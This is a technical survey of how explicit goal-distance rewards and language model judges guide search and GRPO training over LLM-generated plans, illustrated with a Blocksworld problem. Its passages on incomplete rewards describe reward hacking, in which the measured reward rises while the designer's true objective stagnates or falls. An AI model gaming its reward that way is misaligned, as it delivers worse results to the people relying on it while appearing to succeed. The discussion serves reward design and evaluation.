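# Explicit goal-distance rewards and language model judges as guides for search over language model outputs

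## How a reward steers search over language model outputs

Automated planning is the problem of finding a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, can write many different plans for the same problem, but on a hard problem most of them fail. A program that gets its plans from a language model therefore needs to rank them, and the number it ranks them by is called the reward. A designer can write the reward by hand, for instance as the distance left to the goal, or prompt a language model to judge each plan.

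A search generates many candidates for one problem and uses a reward to pick among them or to choose where to look next. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the language model itself, so that it produces high-reward outputs more often.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, uses the standard definition of a planning problem. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. The problem supplies an initial state and a list of goal conditions. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and all the goal conditions hold at the end. A goal test returns yes exactly when a state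 meets every goal condition. The transition model is whatever computes the next state from the current state and an action.

The running example comes from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a gripper moves blocks on a table. The domain is old, but *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) still uses it. The gripper can pick up a block from the table, put down a held block on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. It holds one block at a time and can grasp only a block with nothing on top. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives these rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so a program can check any proposed plan.

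At the start, block C sits on block A, and A and B sit on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Step | Action | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C in the gripper; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B in the gripper; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table |
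| 5 | Pick up A | A in the gripper; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift and one to release. A and B have to move because the goal puts them somewhere new, and C has to move because it is in the way of A.

Planning textbooks call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research. Achieving either goal condition first blocks the other. Putting B on C first buries A under both blocks, while clearing A and putting it on B first traps B under A. Three blocks allow only 22 states, so a conventional planner solves the problem immediately without a language model. The problem is useful because one can work out by hand how a given reward affects the search.

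### Where the candidates come from

The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to next actions or outputs. When a language model is the policy, a program puts the problem into a prompt and samples continuations, which vary. Each can be a whole plan or a single next action.

Sampling single actions requires a transition model, because the program has to know which state each action leads to. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used separate prompts to make the same language model propose actions and predict the resulting states. (For Blocksworld, they listed the legal actions by rule and used the model's probability for each one as part of the reward.) Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, kept much of this design but computed the next state with PDDLGym, a program that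 executes the formal rules, because it was faster and more reliable. If a language model instead predicts the next state and wrongly says that block A is clear while block C is still on it, any reward computed from that prediction is for a state the action does not lead to.

### Best-of-N and beam search

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The program samples N complete plans, computes a reward for each and keeps the highest. The reward has no influence on what the model writes, which puts a ceiling on the result. If each sample is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the N is valid is

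$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model's output is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent outputs is correct is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $N = 20$, this is 64 percent for $p = 0.05$ but only 2 percent for $p = 0.001$. Even a perfect reward cannot do better, since it can only choose from what the model wrote. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that all methods that score finished outputs have this limit. They keep the candidates diverse, but fail when the model rarely produces a correct one.

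Beam search brings the reward in earlier. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, a study of reward models for agents, describe the version that language model agents use:

1. Sample $W_1 \times W_2$ first actions.
2. Compute the reward of each resulting state.
3. Keep the $W_1$ states with the highest rewards and drop the rest.
4. Sample $W_2$ next actions from each state that remains, and return to step 2 until every remaining plan has ended.

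Xia and colleagues set both numbers to five, so a six-step plan takes 150 reward computations, compared with five for best-of-5. The extra computation lets the program use its later samples on plans that have begun well, or at least received high rewards.

A beam search cannot return to a state it has dropped. In the running example, the only legal first actions are unstacking C and picking up B. A beam that keeps a single state must choose between them by a single comparison. If picking up B gets the higher reward, the search can no longer find the six-action plan. The shortest plan it can still find has eight actions, because the gripper must first put B back down.

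Errors in the reward also build up over repeated filtering. The more candidates a program compares by noisy scores, the more likely the winner is to be a state that the reward overrates. Fadeeva and colleagues cite work showing that a wider beam can lower accuracy for this reason. Their own method samples one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that rises with its score, so a low-scoring step sometimes survives. It makes at most five proposals, and if it accepts none, it picks one of them at random, weighted by score.

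### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial plans and can return to a branch it passed over earlier. Each node is a state and each edge is an action. The search repeats four phases until its budget runs out. The details below follow Hao and colleagues.

In the selection phase, the program walks down from the initial state. At each state $s$ it takes the action with the highest score under a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

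$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}} \right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. The first term favours actions that have led to high reward so far. The second is larger for actions the search has seldom tried, and $w$ sets the balance between them.

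Suppose the search has visited the initial state of the blocks problem ten times. It picked up B seven times, with an estimate of 0.6, and unstacked C three times, with an estimate of 0.5. For $w = 1$, picking up B scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and unstacking C scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. The search therefore unstacks C, which is the right first move, despite its lower estimate. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the scores become 6.57 and 5.88, and the search picks up B. A designer who rescales the reward in this procedure therefore has to adjust $w$ as well. Best-of-N and beam search, by contrast, depend only on how the reward ranks the candidates.

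When selection reaches a leaf of the tree, the expansion phase adds new states. The language model proposes several actions, and the transition model computes the state each one leads to. The simulation phase then extends the plan from there, taking the proposed action with the highest immediate reward at each step, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. Finally, back-propagation uses the rewards along this path to update $Q$ for every action on it.

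The search uses the reward to choose steps during simulation and to update $Q$ during back-propagation. It usually uses the reward again at the end to pick one path from the finished tree. Hao and colleagues found that taking the path with the highest reward often worked best. Their reward for Blocksworld combined the action's log-probability under the language model with a score for the number of goal conditions met, plus a very large bonus for meeting all of them. With this reward, the search solved far more problems than step-by-step prompting of the same model.

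$Q$ can summarise many simulations by their maximum reward or their average. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) advise using the maximum where a checker returns yes or no, as with software tests, and the average where rewards vary a lot between simulations.

### Guidance, acceptance and the true objective

These procedures can use a reward to choose what to explore next (guidance) or to decide whether a finished plan counts as solved (acceptance). Poor guidance wastes computation and may use up the budget before the search finds a valid plan. When acceptance is poor, the user receives a plan that does not work.

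Some systems are designed to separate guiding the search from accepting a solution. CORE, a search method from Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), checks partial plans as it goes, but only a separate final check can accept a complete plan. When a partial plan fails, CORE permanently rules out a combination of decisions only if a sound checker has established that no valid solution contains it. A language model's opinion about the cause of the failure may influence only the order of exploration. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) similarly distinguishes hard critics, which check correctness, from soft critics, which assess matters such as style. Language models may serve as soft critics, but the hard critics ensure that an accepted plan is correct.

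Other systems use one score both to guide the search and to decide whether a plan reaches the goal. The clearest example is best-of-N with a language model judge and no goal test, which returns the top-scoring plan even when all N are wrong. The search of Hao and colleagues is an intermediate case. Its large bonus for meeting every goal condition works as a goal test, but the language model predicts the state being tested, so a prediction error can earn the bonus for a plan that fails. It is therefore worth checking the finished plan with a separate validator, as Valmeekam and colleagues do with the plans in their benchmark.

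Even a correct goal test may leave out part of what the designer wants. The true objective is what the designer wants from a plan, whether or not any program can compute it, and the reward is a computable substitute. *PlanBench* gives an example in which the language model GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan took six actions instead of four because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The validator recorded a success, which is correct if the designer only wants the blocks in place but incomplete if the designer also cares about the gripper's time.

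Zhang and Liu addressed this gap by giving each action a cost (3 for stacking, 1 for picking up). They showed two six-action plans with total costs of 14 and 11. Their reward for reaching the goal is 100 minus the cost so far, so the lower-cost plan ranks higher. This kind of fix covers only the preferences that the designer thought of and could put into numbers. The rest leave room for reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the true objective stagnates or falls.

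### One GRPO update

Reinforcement learning can use the same rewards to change the policy. A common method for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a model for mathematics, programming and logic. With the blocks problem as the training question, one update works as follows.

1. Store a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sample a group of $G$ plans from it. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 outputs per question and DeepSeekMath 64.
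2. Compute a reward $r_i$ for each plan $o_i$. This is the only place where the reward enters, and any source will do: DeepSeekMath used a trained reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules for its reasoning tasks.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the plan compares with the rest of its group. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the advantage of plan $o_i$ is

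$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

4. Adjust the model's parameters to make plans with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each plan the update tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is the question and $\pi_\theta$ the policy under training. The clipping limits the size of the change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good plan brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

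5. Subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the model. Not every variant keeps this step; *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it.

Suppose 4 of 16 plans pass the goal test and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each valid plan has an advantage of 1.73 and each invalid one −0.58. If only one plan passes, its advantage is 3.87. If all pass, or none, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation.)

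Because the method normalizes rewards within each group, adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. If a judge gives fifteen plans 0.50 and one plan 0.51, the last plan gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only valid plan in the group, though the difference may be noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the method's biases, because a smaller spread of rewards in a group leads to larger advantages.

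In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a plan gets the same advantage. If a failed plan correctly began by unstacking C, that step is therefore penalised too, and only comparison with many other plans corrects this. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a reward for each step, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This did better than a single reward at the end, but it requires a score for every step.

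### What remains afterwards

The rewards used in a search leave the language model unchanged. Wei and colleagues describe the reward in search as a temporary signal for a single problem, and the reward in reinforcement learning as a lasting change to the model's parameters. A search that overrates a bad plan spoils one answer, and a goal test can still catch the mistake, but training that overrates the plan makes similar plans more likely on later problems, including those without a goal test.

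Training may change the model less than it appears to. After GRPO training, the DeepSeekMath model did better when a majority vote over several samples chose the answer, but it was no more likely to get at least one of those samples right. The paper interprets this to mean that training made correct answers more frequent without adding much basic ability. The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, tested on two sets of mathematics questions, so it does not settle what longer training can do.

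A program can also combine the two uses by running a search, keeping the plans with the highest rewards and training the model on them. Wei and colleagues trace this practice through many recent systems. It lets an error in the search reward persist in the model after the search ends.

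## Goal-distance rewards and judge rewards defined

An explicit reward comes from a fixed, inspectable procedure designed for the domain, while a judge reward comes from prompting a language model to assess a candidate. Each type has several variants, and even two variants of the same type can steer a search in opposite directions.

### Goal test, goal count and distance to the goal

Let $s$ be the set of facts that hold in a state and $G$ the set of goal conditions. Written as a reward, the goal test is

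$$r_{\text{test}}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G\subseteq s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the blocks problem, $G$ contains "A on B" and "B on C", and only one of the 22 states meets both. During a search, the test gives 0 to both a nearly complete plan and a hopeless one.

The goal count gives partial credit. It is the share of goal conditions that the state meets:

$$r_{\text{count}}(s)=\frac{|G\cap s|}{|G|}.$$

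Hao and colleagues used a score of this kind in their tree search. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), which presents a planning method for language model agents, adopted that score for Blocksworld.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use a more general form:

$$R(s,g)=1-\lVert s-\phi(g)\rVert.$$

Here $g$ is the goal, which may be a sentence in ordinary language. The function $\phi$ translates the goal into a state, and the bars stand for some distance between states. If the distance is the share of goal conditions that $s$ fails to meet, the formula gives the goal count. The reward is 1 at the goal and lower elsewhere, but the distance does not necessarily shrink as the remaining work does.

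### The goal count on the blocks problem

The first seven rows of this table follow the six-action plan. The last three are states off that path.

| State | Goal conditions met | Block heuristic | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: C on A, B on the table | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C in the gripper | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All blocks on the table | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B in the gripper, A and C on the table | 0 | 3 | 3 |
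| B on C, A on the table | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A in the gripper, B on C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal: A on B, B on C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B in the gripper, C on A | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| B on C, C on A | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| A on B, C on the table | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The gripper can start by picking up B and stacking it on C. That raises the count from 0 to 1, but the number of actions still needed rises from 6 to 8, because A is now under two blocks. The gripper has to take off B and put it down, take off C and put it down, and then carry out the last four steps of the original plan. The count falls back to 0 for five states and rises above 1 only with the final action.

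The first three correct actions earn no reward. After two actions, a beam search that ranks states by the count therefore puts the trap first, because it is the only state reachable by then that meets any condition. GRPO has the same problem, because a plan that stops after two actions with B on C gets a higher reward than one that stops after three correct actions. The four states in the table that meet exactly one condition range from one to eight actions away from the goal.

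The count also depends on how the designer writes the goal. A tower with A on B and B on C can only stand if C is on the table. Adding "C on the table" as a third condition doesn't change which states pass the goal test, but putting C on the table now raises the count to 1, the same as the trap.

### Estimating the remaining work

The last column of the table is the cost-to-go when every action costs 1. Its negative would be an ideal reward for guidance, because the search could always take an action that lowers the remaining cost. But computing the cost-to-go means solving the planning problem, which is easy with 22 states but impractical in large domains. A heuristic is an estimate of the cost-to-go that is practical to compute.

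The heuristic in the table counts two actions for each block that has to move, and one for a block already in the gripper. A block has to move if it rests on the wrong thing, or if any block beneath it has to move. In the trap state this gives 6, because all three blocks have to move. The true figure is 8, because B has to move twice. The heuristic underestimates here, but it still ranks the trap below the state with all blocks on the table, which gets 4. (It is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, and some search guarantees depend on that.)

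It does not help choose the first action, since picking up B and unstacking C both lead to an estimate of 5. Writing it also took more knowledge of the domain than writing the goal count, which needs only the list of conditions. This heuristic relies on the fact that a block cannot move while another sits on it.

### Scores from a simulator

Some problems have no list of goal conditions. Sprueill, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *CHEMREASONER*, searched for catalysts that a language model proposed and computed the reward from simulated energies. A reaction can follow several pathways, each a sequence of intermediate molecules bound to the catalyst's surface. If $E_t$ is the binding energy (the adsorption energy) of the intermediate at step $t$, the reward for catalyst $c$ is

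$$r(c)=-\min_{p\,\in\,\text{paths}}\ \max_{t\,\in\,p}\,(E_t-E_{t-1}).$$

The program finds the largest upward jump in energy on each pathway, and the reward is the negative of the smallest of these jumps. If a catalyst has two pathways with largest jumps of 0.9 and 0.7 electronvolts, its reward is −0.7. A catalyst whose best pathway has a largest jump of 0.5 gets −0.5 and ranks higher. This score can guide a search, but no value means that the problem is solved, so a designer who wants a goal test has to add a threshold.

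### Forms of judge reward

A judge's prompt contains the problem, one or more candidates and instructions for assessing them. The simplest prompts ask for a numerical rating. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) writes this rating as $J(a)$, where $a$ is the output, and points out that it depends only on the prompt's instructions and the model's internal idea of a good output.

Whole-number scores often tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found a tie rate of 27 percent when a judge compared attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that an agent solves on a computer's command line. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and Kwok and colleagues use the average:

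$$R(x,\tau)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}p(v_g\mid x,\tau)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $x$ is the task, $\tau$ the attempt, $v_1,\dots,v_G$ the possible scores and $\phi(v_g)$ the numerical value of each. (They also average over several criteria and repeated runs.) Suppose a judge gives one plan a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of an 8, and gives another plan 90 and 10 percent. The written score is 7 for both, while the averages are 7.4 and 7.1. The model learns nothing new about the plans this way; the program just throws away less of what the model has computed.

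A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question. Hao and colleagues describe a reward computed by asking the model whether a reasoning step is correct and taking the probability that the next word is "Yes". Another of their rewards, the log-probability of an action, measures how likely the model is to write that action, without asking the model to assess it. They found the log-probability informative near the goal and less reliable far from it.

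Pairwise judges see two candidates and pick the better one. Comparing every pair among 16 plans takes 120 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by comparing each plan with two random neighbours and then with a few leaders, which takes 58 comparisons with three leaders. Each plan appears once in each position in the opening round, in case the model favours one position. They convert scores into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

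$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

Rescaling $R$ to between 0 and 1 beforehand caps this preference at 0.73, even when a perfect plan is compared with a worthless one. The preference works for ranking plans, but it should not be read as the probability that the judge is right.

With a rubric, the judge checks separate criteria. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, give criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which counts if the judge answers that the candidate meets the criterion. Over a whole rubric, their reward amounts to

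$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)},$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. A rubric for the blocks problem might give 5 points for reaching the goal, 4 for breaking no rules and −2 for moving a block unnecessarily. A valid plan with a wasted move then scores 7/9, or 0.78, if the judge answers all three questions correctly. The goal test would give it full marks.

Finally, the prompt can include a reference answer $r$, which makes the score $J(a,r)$. One such prompt, from an early study of language model judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), contains instructions to compare the answer with the reference, correct any mistakes and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls judging against a reference answer objective judgment, as opposed to subjective judgment, where there is no known answer. Judging against a reference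 suits problems with a single correct answer. A planning problem usually has many valid plans, so a judge that looks for agreement with one reference plan may reject a different plan that works.

### Judges and trained reward models

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists trained reward models as a source of reward separate from rules and judges. A trained reward model is a network with parameters adjusted to reproduce labels, such as which of two answers a person preferred. A designer can change what a judge rewards by editing its prompt, but changing what a trained reward model rewards usually takes new labels and more training.

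The form of a scorer's output does not show whether it is a judge or a trained reward model. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, as a judge might, but it first trains the model on solutions with correctness labels, so the model is a trained reward model. Prometheus, a language model trained to apply whatever rubric is in the prompt, is in between. Yang and colleagues discuss it under judges but say it effectively serves as a learned reward model. The difference is partly one of degree, because the general-purpose models used as judges have also been trained on human preferences.

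### Computable, inspectable, exact and complete

People often call rule-based rewards "verifiable", which can suggest four properties at once:

- A reward is computable if a program can return it for every candidate within the budget.
- It is inspectable if a person can trace why a candidate got its score.
- It is exact if the number always equals the quantity it is meant to measure.
- It is complete if that quantity covers everything the designer wants.

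The cost-to-go is exact and inspectable, but it cannot be computed in a large domain. A reward can also be inexact even when its code is readable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

A reward can also be exact but incomplete. Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi call this kind of gap a specification error and distinguish it from verifier error, in which the checker misapplies its own criterion. A more accurate judge reduces only verifier error. In one experiment they describe, a strong judge applied medical rubrics during training without becoming less accurate,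 but judges without access to the rubrics still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that rule-based rewards are hard to game when passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. This requires the reward to be exact and complete. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces. They treat verifiable rewards as easier to audit than free-form preference labels, but do not assume that they are complete or impossible to game.

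### Cases on the boundary

Some rewards fit neither family neatly. All the rewards in this table are computable, at least at the scale where people use them.

| Reward | Inspectable | Exact | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test on a state computed by formal rules | Yes | Yes | Only if the goal conditions list everything wanted |
| Energy score from a neural simulator | The formula, but not the energies | No | Only for the pathways and energies it includes |
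| Coded similarity on a state extracted by a language model | The formula and the extracted state | No | Only if the extracted goal is |
| Judge with a reference answer | The prompt and the reference | No | Only if the reference is |

The simulator in *CHEMREASONER* is a graph neural network, which takes a structure of connected atoms as input. It was trained to predict energies calculated with density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method. The reward formula is explicit and no language model assesses the catalysts, but the formula uses the network's predicted energies, which may be wrong for catalysts unlike those in the training data. A search for extreme values could favour such errors. Sprueill and colleagues also had a language model propose five possible pathways and chose two by hand for each application, so a catalyst that works by another pathway gets the wrong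 score. One can reasonably class this reward as explicit if one expects the errors of a trained model. The designer can check the finalists with the slower physical calculation, which is not an option with most judges.

In StateFactory, a system by Shen and colleagues, a language model extracts the state and code computes its distance from the goal. The model turns each text observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table", and rewrites the goal in the same form. For each goal object, the code finds the best match in the current state, scoring each match by multiplying the similarity of the names by the average similarity of the attributes. The reward is the average of the best scores over the goal objects.

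Readers can check the extracted list to see which object lowered the score, which a bare judge score does not allow. But an error in extraction, or in predicting the next state, makes the code score the wrong state. The similarities come from a text-embedding model, a network that represents phrases as vectors. Replacing it with a weaker one raised the system's average error from about 0.30 to 0.45 on the EPIC scale defined below. The goal used for scoring can also change, because the language model revises its interpretation of the goal at every step. StateFactory is therefore best seen as a hybrid that applies an explicit scoring rule to inputs produced by learned models.

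A language model that is given the reference answer still counts as a judge. Its task is easier, since it only has to decide whether two answers match, but it still makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The reference can also be wrong, as it is for 11 percent of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval.

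*SearchArt* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information, checks each answer with fixed rules first and calls a judge with the reference answer only if the rules are inconclusive. In its formula, the rules can return 1 or "inconclusive", but never 0, so every wrong answer goes to the judge unless the rules accept it by mistake. The judge can accept correct answers whose wording the rules did not expect, but adding the rules cannot make the system stricter than the judge alone.

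*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead adds the two kinds of reward together to train a model that predicts how an environment will respond. A rubric judge's score has a weight of 0.9 and a rule-based check's score has a weight of 0.1, each on a scale up to 25. A wrong prediction that gets 25 from the judge and 0 from the check therefore scores 22.5, which is higher than the 20.5 for a correct prediction that gets 20 from the judge and 25 from the check. The check can reverse the judge's ranking of two predictions only if the judge's scores are less than 2.8 points apart.

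### False positives and false negatives

When a reward accepts or rejects each candidate, its false-positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\beta$ is the share of correct candidates it rejects. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 plans, 20 of them valid, and accepts 16 valid plans and 8 invalid ones. Then $\alpha$ is 8/80, or 10 percent, and $\beta$ is 4/20, or 20 percent.

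The share of accepted plans that are valid also depends on how often the policy succeeds. In this example, it is two thirds. On a harder problem where only 10 plans in 1,000 are valid, the same judge would accept 8 valid plans and 99 invalid ones, so 93 percent of the plans it accepts would be invalid.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that in best-of-N, drawing more samples fully compensates for false negatives. That holds if there are no false positives. Otherwise the program is choosing blindly among the accepted plans, and its accuracy approaches the share of those that are valid:

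$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a sampled plan is valid. In the example with 20 valid plans in 100, this limit is 67 percent. Without false negatives it would be 71 percent, and no number of samples closes that gap.

Gupta and Joshi combine the two rates into $J=1-\alpha-\beta$, which is 0.7 in the example. $J$ is the average reward of valid plans minus that of invalid ones, so under GRPO it scales the learning signal before the division by the standard deviation. On MATH-500, they report that a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4 percent false negatives, which gives $J=0.90$. The language model verifier with 33.6 percent false positives also had 16.2 percent false negatives, so its $J$ is only 0.50. Judges and trained reward models can also lean towards rejection. One reward model accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected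 39.2 percent of correct ones.

A checker's error rate depends on the candidates it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and whose false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger. The rate also depends on what counts as correct. If the designer cares about the reasoning as well as the answer, a correct answer with faulty steps is a false positive when the checker accepts it.

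### Selection error

Selection error is the probability that a reward ranks the worse of two candidates higher, counting a tie as half an error because the program then has to choose at random. For a reward that only accepts or rejects, it follows from the two rates. Given one valid and one invalid plan, and independent errors, the order is wrong with probability $\alpha\beta$ and tied with probability $\alpha(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\alpha)$. Adding half the ties gives

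$$\alpha\beta+\tfrac12\big[\alpha(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\alpha)\big]=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

This is 15 percent for the judge in the example. On MATH-500 it would be 5 percent for the rule-based checker and 25 percent for the language model verifier.

Kwok and colleagues measured this directly, as the share of pairs in which a judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a finer scoring scale raised that share from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, so the selection error fell from 26.9 to 22.5 percent.

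The measure also applies to partial plans. The table of block states contains 44 pairs in which one state needs fewer actions than the other. The goal count ranks 8 of these pairs in the wrong order and ties on 16, for a selection error of 36 percent. The block heuristic ranks 2 in the wrong order and ties on 3, for a selection error of 8 percent.

When a reward only guides the search and a separate verifier decides which candidates to accept, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses the probability that a candidate with score $r$ passes the verifier. If 30 percent of plans with a score of 0.9 pass and only 10 percent of plans with a score of 0.5 do, checking the high-scoring plans first saves time. If 10 percent of each group pass, the score doesn't help decide which plans to check first, however confident the judge appears.

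### EPIC distance

Selection error ignores how far apart two scores are. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, compares the numbers themselves. It first removes any difference between two rewards that amounts to potential-based shaping, an added term that leaves the best policy unchanged. It then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between what remains, over a chosen sample of state changes, and converts it into a distance:

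$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Shen and colleagues use a simpler version, which takes the correlation between predicted and true rewards along each sequence of steps.

In that version, the goal count can be compared with the negative of the number of actions still needed. Over the seven states of the six-action plan, the correlation is 0.88 and the distance 0.24. A ten-action plan that first falls into the trap and then recovers gives a correlation of 0.62 and a distance of 0.44. The block heuristic gives 0 on the short plan and 0.16 on the long one. (If a plan never meets any goal condition, its goal count is constant and the correlation is undefined, so an evaluation needs a convention for such cases.)

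The goal count therefore looks much better on a sample without the trap. The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues accounts for this. It bounds the true reward lost by following the best policy for a substitute reward. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a factor $K$, which grows when the policies often make state changes that are rare in the sample. If a policy makes a change that the sample leaves out, the theorem gives no bound.

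A large distance does not prove that the loss is large, since in some environments every policy does equally well. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no distance of EPIC's type can bound the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC ignores scale too, so the distance between a reward and ten times that reward is 0, although multiplying the reward by ten changed which block the gripper picked up first in the earlier example of Monte Carlo tree search.

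## What search can guarantee under each kind of reward

A search is sound if every plan it returns is valid, complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists, and optimal if the plan it returns has the lowest possible cost. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) warn researchers working on language model planners in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that these properties are not interchangeable. Explicit rewards can support proofs of all three, which is the main theoretical argument for using them. The proofs rest on different premises, and only some of these premises fail when a language model judge supplies the reward.

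### Soundness

Suppose a program returns a plan only if it passes a replay from the initial state. At each step, the program checks the action's preconditions and computes the next state, and at the end it applies the goal test. If every check and computed state is correct, then by induction the last computed state is the one the plan leads to. If the goal test is also exact, the plan is valid.

The proof requires a correct transition model and an exact goal test. It holds regardless of where the plan came from or which reward guided the search. The search therefore accepts no invalid plan, even if a language model proposes the actions and a poor judge ranks them.

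LLM-Modulo is built on this fact. A language model writes a plan, external checkers accept or reject it, and a controller turns their feedback into the next prompt. For formal planning problems, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposes using VAL, a standard program that replays a plan under the PDDL rules, as the checker. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. It solved only about 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the same actions and facts misleading names. The loop returned nothing for most Mystery Blocksworld problems, but it was equally sound in all three domains, since it never returned an invalid plan as a solution.

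### Completeness

A complete search eventually finds a valid plan if one exists. Breadth-first search does this by trying every legal action from the initial state, then from each new state, and so on. In the blocks problem, it reaches all 22 states within six steps. If the goal were impossible, such as A on B and B on A, the search would run out of new states and report that no plan exists.

Sampling plans from a language model gives a weaker guarantee. Repeated sampling is sure to find a valid plan eventually only if the model has some chance of writing one. Many sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, so some valid plans may have no chance of appearing. An LLM-Modulo controller can vary its prompts to get more diverse plans, which helps but doesn't guarantee that a valid plan will be found.

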